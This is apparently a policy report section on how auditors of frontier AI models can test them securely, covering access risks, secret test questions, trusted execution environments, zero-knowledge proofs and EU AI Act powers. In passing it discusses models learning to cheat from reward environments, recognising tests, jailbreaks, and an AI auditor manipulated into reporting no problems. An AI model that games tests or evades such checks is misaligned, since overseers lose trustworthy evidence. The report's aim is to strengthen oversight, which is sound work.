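- **Access persistence:** a login keeps working after the evaluation ends.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

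The taskforce's matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The report's summary lists six types of access and its main text lists seven, but the matrix has eight rows because it gives training data and evaluation results separate rows. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps considerably, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly or a little. The table gives the ratings for four types of access, with some of the controls the taskforce matched to each risk. A dash marks a combination the taskforce did not rate.

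| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals | Seeing evaluation results | Some matching controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – | Systems that block exports; session logs; a duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Need-to-know approval; reviews of query patterns |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Low | None listed |
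| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Medium | Isolated fine-tuning; time limits on testing; disclosure agreements |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High | Secure handling; staff training; a duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Multifactor login; hardware keys; security checks on evaluators |
| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | – | Logins that expire automatically; checks when a job ends |
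| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Vetting; a deadline for telling the developer about dual-use capabilities |

Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, but their table of controls has no entry for it. Isolated fine-tuning, which they list as a control for jailbreaks, would help. An auditor could also work on a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards, since auditors rarely need to change the version customers use.

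The ratings do not measure how much damage an attack would do. The matrix rates querying high for jailbreaks and reading internals high for theft, but a jailbreak's effect on the model ends with the session, while stolen weights cannot be recovered. A body that used the matrix to set its access rules would need to estimate the harm separately.

The ratings are based on expert judgement, and the report calls them indicative. Google supported the project. The taskforce considered access by evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not by government regulators, so its findings apply more directly to auditors visiting an international body than to the body's own inspectors. The taskforce left out open models and did not rate the risk of storing several companies' models together.

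### Findings that could help an attacker

Test questions can themselves be dangerous. To learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester needs hard questions about how to make one and the correct answers, which together could serve as part of a manual. Researchers who run or publish such studies may also break national security laws or weapons treaties by mistake, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many therefore test harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. A body could show these tests to an auditor more freely, but the auditor would have to judge whether a model that is good at the harmless task would also be good at the dangerous one.

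Successful elicitation methods, meaning the prompts, tools and training recipes that bring out a model's full ability, are sensitive too. Auditors need to know them because a weak method makes a model look safer than it is, but an attacker could use the successful methods on that model or a similar one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest between competitors, but notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share.

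Detailed results can show an attacker where to start. If a model scores 80% on questions about one way of making a toxin and 10% on another, the attacker knows which method to ask it about. Thurnherr also warns that leaked results could draw malicious actors to lines of research they would otherwise have ignored, and that an estimate of how useful a model could be to criminals might give them a reason to steal it. A summary that gives results only in broad bands would avoid much of this risk.

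Details of unpatched software flaws usually need to stay secret only until most users have installed a fix. After that, they do little harm and may help other programmers. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix more than 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. No comparable fix exists for a biological method. Weaknesses in a model's safeguards fall somewhere in between, because the developer can repair its own model while the same trick still works on a competitor's. Reports of break-ins at AI companies are especially sensitive, since they could show thieves how to reach the model weights.

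Physical controls protect findings less well than weights. A guarded room or secure hardware can stop an auditor from copying a file, but an auditor who has understood an elicitation method will remember it after leaving. The main protections are choosing auditors carefully and showing each one only what the audit question requires.

### Deciding what to publish, redact or classify

Thurnherr proposes a simple procedure for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the international network of institutes. When something seems useful to share, officials would ask whether it includes sensitive company information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are clearly no, the institute would share it. If either is yes, the institute would keep it from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. Unclear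 cases would depend on national priorities.

Under this procedure, the institutes would freely share evaluation standards and definitions of AI incidents. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods or results for models already on the market. They would not share weights, access to unreleased models or pre-release test results through the network. That is a sensible default for an informal network, but it would exclude an international auditor before a model's release, when an audit could do the most good.

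Companies usually promise to publish their evaluations unless the information is hazardous or commercially sensitive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such promises, quotes one company's pledge to take care with both kinds of information. The reviewers wanted more detailed redaction criteria, set in advance, to limit the company's discretion. The Paris Call's promise to publish "non-sensitive" findings leaves similar room for discretion. Governments can also classify a finding, which may prevent even a willing company from releasing it.

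The published report on the Hugging Face break-in is a recent example. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI removed non-public data from the final report and changed its structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said that their main conclusions had not changed, but outside readers cannot check this without seeing the earlier draft. Secrecy could explain the missing data, but it is a poor reason to change a report's tone.

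Whoever redacts a report also has to consider what readers could learn by combining it with what they already know. The seemingly harmless names of older models helped the Mythos intruders find the new model. An auditor cannot predict every such combination and will sometimes remove too much or too little.

### Why auditors keep secrets from developers

Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer who knows the tests can train for them. Suppose a model can answer 60% of an auditor's 200 dangerous questions. If the developer has seen 100 of them and trains the model to refuse those, the model will answer none of the 100 and about 60 of the rest. Its score falls to 30%, though its knowledge hasn't changed. An auditor who knows which questions leaked could notice that the model scores 0% on those and 60% on the others, but this comparison would be impossible if all 200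 had leaked.

An auditor's tests can leak through use, because the developer can record the questions sent to a model on its servers. The auditor therefore needs a supply of new questions, or a way to run the tests where the developer cannot read them.

Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible where feasible, and the criteria to be protected against gaming. An auditor could do both by publishing the method and a few sample questions while keeping the other questions secret. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full set before the test and reveal the questions later, if they are safe to publish. Anyone could then confirm that the auditor had not changed the questions after seeing the answers.

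Too much secrecy can make companies and states distrust a review. In August 2026, the Trump administration told a few technology firms that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of AI models, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. People in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. An international body would face more suspicion, because a state whose company failed a secret test could claim that the test was unfair. The body should at least publish the rules and let independent specialists read the secret test questions.

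### Trade secrets that are also evidence

AI companies worry that evaluators who work on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. The worry is reasonable because several companies are likely to want the same few evaluators. A description of a successful training method could save a rival months of work, even if nobody copied any files.

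Thurnherr adds that companies may stop giving information to an institute that shares it too widely, unless the law compels them to. An international body would have even more trouble getting information, because the officials reading its reports might work for governments that want their own companies to catch up. Confidentiality agreements are of limited use if a government protects the person who breaks them.

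Critics reply that the companies' secrets are often the evidence an auditor needs. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, developers closely guard their reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards during training. But if a task rewards cheating, the model may learn to cheat, and an auditor who cannot inspect the task might never find out why. Charnock and colleagues, in their work on access levels, also acknowledge that sharing internal test results helps outsiders check a company's claims but increases the security risk.

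Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI may withhold information from one of its assessors, Apollo Research, to protect intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Withholding information from an auditor is more serious than redacting it from a published report, because an auditor who has read the redacted passage can still warn that it mattered, while nobody outside the company may know what the auditor was never shown. The argument about rivals therefore justifies limits on publication better than limits on what auditors may see.

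Companies can let auditors see part of some sensitive material without revealing all of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting evaluators inspect a random sample of training environments on company computers, since such data is mainly sensitive in bulk. A random sample would probably reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If one environment in 1,000 rewarded sabotage, an auditor who saw 50 of them would have about a 5% chance of finding it.

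Other secrets will remain in dispute. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to leave out of the public version. The evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement would stay on record. This would make it harder to withhold an embarrassing finding by calling it dangerous, but an international body would first need a reviewer acceptable to rival states.

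### Three reports on the same audit

Tiered reporting gives different readers different amounts of detail. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to a company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, and publish a summary or a redacted version. An international body could send a full report to a few cleared readers, a summary to its member states and a verdict to the public.

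| Reader | What the reader receives | What the reader can still check | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared readers | Full report with questions, methods and transcripts | Whether the questions were hard enough and the transcripts support the conclusion | That the transcripts are complete and come from the right model |
| Member states | Summary with the model version, level of access, number of runs, broad results and list of redactions | Whether that access and number of runs could support the claim, and whether the body tests companies alike | That the questions were good and no redaction hides a contrary result |
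| The public | Verdict, date and auditor's name | Whether the auditor has declared ties to the developer, and whether later incidents contradict the verdict | Almost everything else |

If the summary reports 300 independent clean runs, a member state can work out the 1% upper bound on the failure rate for itself, which it could not do from a statement that the model "performed safely". The number of runs would not help anyone build a weapon, so there is little reason to withhold it.

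The body would have to choose the cleared readers carefully. The OPCW could tell all its member states the name of the Salisbury poison, but an AI body could not give every government a working elicitation method and expect it to stay secret. The body could instead let rival groups of states each nominate one or two specialists, who would read the full report and check that the summary was accurate.

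Auditors can also divide the work by specialism. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that general auditors read policies and financial records, while technical evaluators examine weights and dangerous test results in rooms without an outside connection. Fewer people would then know each secret, but the person who signs the overall conclusion might not have seen all the evidence for it.

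Auditors may be able to publish more than a bare verdict safely. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, covering their evidence, the limits of their work and any advice the developer has not followed. The developer would have only a narrow right to redact, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The proposal was made for companies, but an international body could adopt most of it, although its reports might need heavier redaction because they could reveal one state's secrets to another.

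Even publishing only a verdict can reveal sensitive information. If the body announces that an unreleased model is dangerous, thieves learn which one to steal, and they can guess as much if it clears four other models but stays silent about that one. The body could reduce this risk by publishing all its verdicts on fixed dates, after the developers have had time to improve their security, but people deciding whether to use a model already on sale would then have to wait for the warning.

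## Technical ways to examine a model without receiving it

An auditor can test a model without having a copy of it by sending it questions over a connection, working with it in a guarded room, or running an agreed program on hardware meant to hide each side's secrets from the other. The developer can also run the test and supply a mathematical proof that the answers are genuine, but this is still far too slow for large models. Each method requires trusting the developer, the guards, the chip maker or the people who wrote the software.

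### A monitored programming interface

The simplest arrangement is a programming interface, through which the auditor's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. The developer can log all requests, cap their number and cut the connection if they look like an attempt to copy the model. The developer could also offer more than chat, for instance by returning output probabilities, or by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the auditor's data and letting the auditor query it. Returning some activations would allow the deeper evaluations that Tlaie and Farrell call for in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025).

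This method is cheap and already widely used, but the auditor has to trust the developer almost completely. The auditor must believe that the answers come from the right model and that nobody has changed them. The developer can also read the auditor's questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who promise by contract not to keep the questions may still let them into training data by accident. It cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) likewise argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

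An international body would find this harder to accept than a private testing firm would. For example, a government that contributed questions based on its own chemical weapons research would hardly want a foreign company to be able to read them.

### A secure room

Auditors can instead examine the model in a secure room, on computers with no outside connection. They leave their phones at the door, and a guard checks anything they take out. This allows almost any kind of test, including fine-tuning and experiments on activations, and lets auditors change plans partway through, as investigators often need to. Scher and Thiergart suggest such a room for evaluations that go beyond a fixed list of questions.

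If the developer owns the room and the computers, the auditor has to trust that the computers are running the right model and that nobody is recording the auditor's questions. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of the site. The inspecting side would supply, guard and operate a small group of computers in an inner room. The inspected side would control the outer room, where it could block radio signals, limit what leaves by cable and search people on their way out. The developer would load its weights onto the inspecting side's computers and rely on its own guards to stop the weights from leaving. Someone could bribe a guard, but developers already face that risk in their own data centres.

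The computers would cost little by the industry's standards. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte of memory, which requires at least 13 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $30,000 a chip, the price Baker and colleagues use, the chips would cost about $390,000. Servers, guards and travel would cost extra, and fine-tuning needs considerably more memory.

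A locked room needs no new technology, but both verification papers list a computing site trusted by rival states among the things that still have to be built. Such a site would be a target for thieves if it were at the international body's headquarters, while placing it at the developer's site would make the auditor more dependent on the host's goodwill.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's operator. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the processor decrypts data only inside this protected area and encrypts it again before it returns to main memory. In remote attestation, the hardware provides a signed statement of which code it is running, and a distant party can check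 that statement. The chip signs with a secret key that depends on numbers built into it at the factory, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that anyone can use to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that users can thus get their information from the chip instead of its operator.

A developer and an auditor can both send secrets to such a machine without showing them to each other. Both have to trust the chip maker and assume that whoever runs the machine will not attack it. They also have to approve all the code in advance, which is awkward when the code itself contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only an agreed list of basic operations from public software libraries. If none of those operations can send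 data out of the machine, the other side can approve the code without reading all of it.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives auditors signals from inside the model but not the raw weights, plus a controlled channel for results. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested a similar approach. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that Pour Demain read the activations of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia chips inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform and has an interest in the result. GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, so the test put no secrets at risk.

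They report that the protection slowed GLM-5.1 by about 7% in ordinary use and 33% with the inspection tool attached. The slowdown is larger with the tool because each instruction must be issued separately instead of run from a recorded sequence, which increases encrypted traffic between the main processor and the AI chips. The 33% is relative to an unprotected run with the tool, which is already slow. In another set of timings, apparently for a different model, an ordinary run took 0.445 seconds and a protected run with the tool took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. That delay would be acceptable for an auditor asking a few thousand questions, but not for a company serving millions of customers.

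Simple versions of the technology are already on sale. Microsoft offers a service that runs a language model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and lets outsiders check which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Anthropic has published design principles for running models like its own in a TEE.

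### One audit, step by step

In the earlier example, an international body announced that a developer's model gives novices no real help in making a nerve agent. An auditor wants to repeat the test with 300 secret questions, but the developer will not hand over the weights.

The audit relies on a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of the weights file. The hash changes if even one weight changes, and nobody can recover the weights from it.

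| Step | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights. | The developer has committed itself to one exact file. | Whether customers use that file, or whether the developer has a more dangerous model elsewhere |
| 2. Both sides approve the program that will run the test. | Both know what the program should do, as far as they can read it. | Flaws that neither side noticed, and code that one side has hidden |
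| 3. The model and the questions enter the protected hardware in encrypted form. | Little by itself, since encrypted files could contain anything. | Whether the files are the right ones |
| 4. The hardware sends both sides an attestation report, and they release their keys if it matches the approved program. | A genuine chip has vouched for that program, provided nobody has stolen its signing key. | Code that the report does not cover, and attacks on the hardware |
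| 5. The program fingerprints the decrypted weights, compares the result with the published one and runs the questions. | The answers come from the published file. | Whether the questions were hard enough, and whether the model recognised a test |
| 6. Only the agreed results leave, with a signature. | Nobody changed the results on the way out. | Whether they support the body's announcement, and whether they conceal a small secret |
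| 7. The auditor compares the fingerprint with that of the model in use. | The two models match on the machines the auditor can check. | Machines the auditor cannot check, and any later update |

Both sides must withhold their keys until the fourth step. If either side released its key earlier, a dishonest operator could load a different program and read everything. The auditor also sends the hardware a fresh random number to include in its report, so that nobody can replay an old report from an honest session.

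If all goes well, the auditor can say that a particular file produced particular answers to 300 questions the developer had not seen. This is much stronger evidence than the developer's word, but it covers only the file, not the product that the public wants to know about.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Some changes may be harmless, such as compressing the weights to save money, which gives the file a new fingerprint but may barely affect the model's answers. But a company could also make the product more dangerous by removing a filter or rewriting the system prompt, and a fingerprint of the weights alone would still match. The fingerprint should therefore cover the filters, the system prompt and the software as well as the weights.

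The cleanest way to compare the two models is to run the public service in TEEs as well, so each server can attest to what it is running. Every server would have to attest, or the auditor would need to check a random sample. Suppose a developer has 1,000 servers and runs a different model on ten of them. An auditor who checks 50 at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and would need to check about 260 to reduce that to 5%. The developer must also declare all its servers, since the auditor cannot sample a server missing from the list.

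Scher and Thiergart suggest weaker checks that need less equipment. The auditor could put some of the test questions to the public service and see whether its answers resemble the tested model's. This would catch a crude substitution, but the developer would see the questions. The developer could also recognise the auditor's account and send its requests to the tested model. Another option is for the auditor to ask for a cryptographically secure audit trail, which is a tamper-evident record of each change to a model. With a good trail, the auditor could confirm that the released version differs from the tested one by only a small amount of extra training. But even a small amount can matter a great deal, as the fine-tuning experiments on unlearned biology showed.

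Confining the weights to a few monitored data centres would make the comparison easier, because there would be fewer places to look. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible in one to five years if the security can withstand insiders working for the host country. It is probably the most practical choice for a joint laboratory with its own data centre, but it would be expensive for a commercial developer that rents servers around the world.

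None of these checks would reveal a stronger model that the developer keeps for its own use. To find one, auditors would need records of all the developer's computing, or an employee willing to tell them about it.

### What an output limit protects

Some data has to leave the hardware an auditor uses, whatever hardware that is. Limiting how much can leave is one of the few protections that still works if the auditor's program is malicious.

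The limit works well for model weights because they are so large. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the outgoing channel carries at most 1 gigabyte a day, then

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a day = 1,000 days.

A thief would need almost three years to copy the uncompressed model off the site, by which time it would probably be out of date. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would cut this to 500 days, and ten auditors with separate channels could finish in 50 days. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole site rather than to each visitor.

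Smaller secrets get through easily. One gigabyte a day is about 11,600 bytes a second, so a 50-page description of a training method, at 3,000 characters a page, would take 13 seconds. A one-sentence trick for getting past the model's refusals would take a hundredth of a second. The same channel could carry about 250 million tokens of the model's answers a day (a token is a word or part of one, averaging about four characters). A rival could train a new model on those answers without taking the weights.

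A tight limit also hinders legitimate work. If each layer of the model produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, an auditor exporting the activations of just one layer would use up the daily gigabyte after 50,000 tokens, or about 200 answers of moderate length. A developer might also refuse to export activations at all, for fear of revealing how the model works.

It is usually better to run the analysis inside the protected hardware. The auditor could run a lie detector there on 3,000 answers and export one four-byte score for each, or 12,000 bytes in total. At 12,000 bytes a day, copying out the weights would take more than 200,000 years. But 12,000 bytes is also enough for four pages of text, which a malicious program could hide in the last digits of the scores. Rounding each score to a whole number from 0 to 100 would still leave room for most of a page. To prevent nearly all leaks,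 the auditor would have to export only a single pass or fail, which would leave very little evidence to show anyone who doubted the result.

Someone has to check the content of the results as well as their size, and review the program that produces them. If the developer does the checking, it could block an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret. A fixed format, agreed before anyone knows the results, would make this harder.

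### Pilots of private evaluation

Organisations have tried evaluations of this kind at least three times. In 2024 Anthropic and Britain's AISI ran a small trial with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset. The trial showed that the software could connect the two organisations, but neither had anything secret to protect. Pour Demain's test examined in more depth a much larger model, GLM-5.1, whose weights were also not secret.

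In the third effort, the developer and the testers both had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a TEE. One tester, the American non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, gives its account of the project in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

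According to Isaac and colleagues, the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. The technical paper by Trask and colleagues is more cautious. The team could not rebuild the model entirely from public software components, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code that handled their questions, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild parts of the operating software to confirm that they matched the published source, and Google's own service signed and checked the attestation report.

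Google, which was not meant to see the questions, also ran the cloud where the test took place. A trusted execution environment is supposed to protect users from the machine's operator, which in this case was Google. The arrangement probably protected well against an accidental leak into training data, which was its main purpose. It protected much less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read the questions, though there is no sign that Google made one. A cloud provider with no stake in the model would have been a better host.

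All the published accounts come from participants. The paper gives no scores for the model, and its figure of less than 5% extra computing comes from Nvidia, which makes the chips. AVERI decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them, so the evaluators had black-box access with better secrecy. They did not look at activations or fine-tune the model.

Even so, the pilot is evidence that a large company will put a proprietary model into such a system. Trask and colleagues found that computing was no longer the main obstacle. Legal agreements and code review took more effort, and the team hopes to automate much of the process. An international body could help by negotiating one standard agreement and approving one set of code for everyone. The pilot's single H100 chip was also too small for the largest models, and the team wants to try clusters next. Scher and Thiergart wrote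 in 2024 that Nvidia's protection worked only on single chips, so Pour Demain's use of eight chips suggests this obstacle is already shrinking.

### Whether the hardware would hold against a state

A company that rents protected hardware mostly worries about criminals and careless staff, but under a treaty the attacker might be the government of the country hosting the machine, which would have unlimited time alone with it.

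Scher and Thiergart concluded that the problem of running a basic evaluation securely was "nearly solved in theory". They expected that it would be feasible in one to four years to prove that the same model was trained, tested and deployed. But they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and thought that replacing the chips could take several years if their flaws could not be fixed.

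Baker and colleagues are also doubtful about security features built into AI chips. Researchers working alone with small budgets have defeated leading companies' protections, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant technologies in 2024. Manufacturers have reason to prefer speed to security, and nobody can fix a flaw in a chip's physical design after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore favour adding separate monitoring devices, which engineers could design for security alone, though these also have unsolved problems.

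Later findings support their doubts. ANSSI concluded in October 2025 that the technology cannot protect data against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. Manufacturers explicitly exclude physical attacks and supply-chain tampering from their security guarantees. ANSSI also found that customers of current cloud services cannot verify every piece of software that loads when a protected machine starts, so a rogue administrator could insert their own. Trask and colleagues describe the protection as failing only if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but on ANSSI's account a determined provider might be able to defeat it alone.

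Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech then demonstrated a physical attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker with physical access to the machine can extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and use them to undermine Nvidia's protection. An AI program could then run without protection. With a stolen signing key, a dishonest host could also send the auditor a convincing report that the hardware's protection was working when it was not. The fourth step of the audit would appear to succeed, and the auditor could not tell from the report that it had failed.

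The attack requires physical access, so guards and cameras are a reasonable defense. ANSSI recommends that users who fear their provider choose one they trust or run dedicated hardware in a place they control. For an international audit, this suggests putting the TEE inside a secure room that both sides guard. The room would stop the host from tampering with the hardware, which would in turn stop anyone in the room from casually copying the model.

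An audit is also a much smaller job than supervising a whole industry. About thirteen chips are enough to test a large model, and the auditor could choose them at random from a shipment, have experts examine a few and keep the rest under seal. The auditor faces the $120 billion problem again in the seventh step, when it wants to know what the developer's ordinary servers are running. States could therefore have fairly secure tests long before they have secure proof that the tested model is the one in use.

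### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing some of the numbers that went into it. To use one on an AI model, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the model on the auditor's question, and produces a proof that the answer came from those weights. The auditor checks the proof on an ordinary computer. Both sides have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but they don't have to trust a chip maker or a guard.

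The price is enormous. Baker and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that such a proof multiplies the computing required by about 500,000. Their estimate uses a model with 13 billion parameters, for which one method took 803 seconds to prove a single token on one chip. Without a proof, the same kind of chip produced 668 tokens a second:

803 × 668 ≈ 536,000.

An audit that collects 300 answers of 200 tokens each requires the model to generate 60,000 tokens. The chip would take about 90 seconds to do this without proofs and about a year and a half with them. The largest models have many times more parameters. Faster methods may have appeared since, but they would have to be thousands of times faster before an auditor could use them routinely.

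Proofs might still be practical for spot checks. If a developer recorded fingerprints of all its answers and had to generate proofs for one token in every million, chosen at random afterwards, its computing use would rise by roughly half. This could eventually help to show that the tested model is the one serving customers, but a developer that used another model for one request in a million would probably escape notice.

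The methods that Baker and colleagues reviewed also reveal the model's architecture (the plan of its layers and connections), which many developers guard closely. Because the developer produces the proof, it normally sees the auditor's questions. A TEE is better on both counts if the hardware is sound. A valid proof establishes only a match, as with the zero-knowledge check on warheads.

Secure multi-party computation, a related technique, lets two parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its inputs private. It would protect the auditor's questions as well as the developer's weights, but *Auditor in a box* warns that its overhead can be prohibitive and that the parties have to specify every calculation formally. The post's alternative is to put an AI model that both sides trust into a sealed machine, let it read everything, and release only its conclusion. Scher and Thiergart describe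 a similar "evaluations bot" that could run repeated experiments and fine-tune the audited model without showing either side the other's secrets. They estimate that AI systems could do such work in one to four years, provided the systems become much better at resisting manipulation. Otherwise, a developer that can write to the machine could try to persuade the AI auditor to report no problems.

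## Legal powers to grant or refuse access

Secure rooms and protected hardware are useful only if a developer must let an auditor in or chooses to. EU law can compel a developer to open a model to outside experts. For part of 2026, the US government kept foreigners, at times including Britain's official testers, from accessing new American models. An international AI body would need powers like the EU's, and would have to work under governments that may restrict access as the United States did.

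### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over providers of general-purpose models, the companies that place models capable of many different tasks on the EU market. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

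The AI Office may conduct an evaluation for either of two purposes. The first is to check whether a provider is complying with the Act, but only if the documents don't settle the question. The second is to investigate a systemic risk, which it can do without reviewing documents first. A systemic risk is one specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, for instance by endangering public health. In both cases, the Office must consult the Board, which represents the member states.

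The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

A rich company might still prefer the fine. The European Commission has a stronger threat in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law.

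### From a suspicion to a test

The scientific panel that advises the European Commission on AI has 60 members, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. That is the maximum under the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU states or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, so no more than 12 can come from elsewhere. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

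The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", the formal warning described in the European Commission's *Article 90*. A panel of 60 needs 31 votes to do so. If the panel wants to see the developer's files before it votes, the member leading the work needs the consent of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and must show that the task is impossible without the files. The AI Office weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets. If it agrees and obtains the files, only the lead member and two contributors may read them, for a limited time. The other 57 members would presumably have to vote based on what those three could tell them.

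The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do about a complete alert. It must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request for files, but the panel's rules don't require the Office to do so when it closes an alert without acting. The Office can also start an evaluation on its own initiative.

If the AI Office goes ahead, it would probably begin with the developer's own test records, perhaps after what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the records did not settle the matter, the Commission could appoint an outside expert to test the model on its behalf. It can find the expert through a public call, a standing list or ordinary procurement, or it can appoint a panel member directly.

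The Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Neither automatically disqualifies the expert. The developer can object in writing but has no veto, unlike a state, which can reject a nuclear inspector. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that he or she does not meet the Act's criteria.

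The European Commission then issues a decision that specifies the access. Its implementing rules on this go further than most proposals for an international body. The decision can cover a programming interface, source code, model weights and the servers that host the model. It can let the expert inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and it can give the expert any access that the developer's own employees have. It may also set a minimum speed, so that a developer cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of questions.

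On paper, such access matches or exceeds AL3, the deepest level proposed by Charnock and colleagues. But Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". A developer could argue that the implementing rules went beyond the Act by adding weights. This argument is weak because Article 92's wording is broad, but a court case might still delay the test until after the model's release.

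Neither article mentions interviews with staff, though auditors need them to learn what the files omit. The structured dialogue covers a provider's internal tests and safeguards, but the provider would presumably choose who speaks for it.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the expert's activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This addresses the worry that developers will read secret test questions and train on them, but it also removes session logs, one of the controls that RUSI's taskforce recommended against model theft. An expert given unlogged access to the weights would have to be very trustworthy. The Commission could ask a neutral party to keep the log, or record only how much data leaves the building, but the rules leave such details to each individual decision.

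### What the expert may say, and to whom

The European Commission's rules require experts to keep what they learn confidential and to maintain security protocols throughout their appointment, in line with Article 78 of the Act. Experts must also comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which imposes professional secrecy even after their work ends. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before the appointment and may end the appointment if those arrangements later prove inadequate. Members of the scientific panel have similar duties and must also follow the EU's rules on classified information.

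The rules give the expert no separate right to publish. If the nerve-agent test went badly and the European Commission played down the result, an expert who released the transcripts would probably be breaking the law. The panel is in a slightly better position, because the Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union", though the last exception could cover a good deal.

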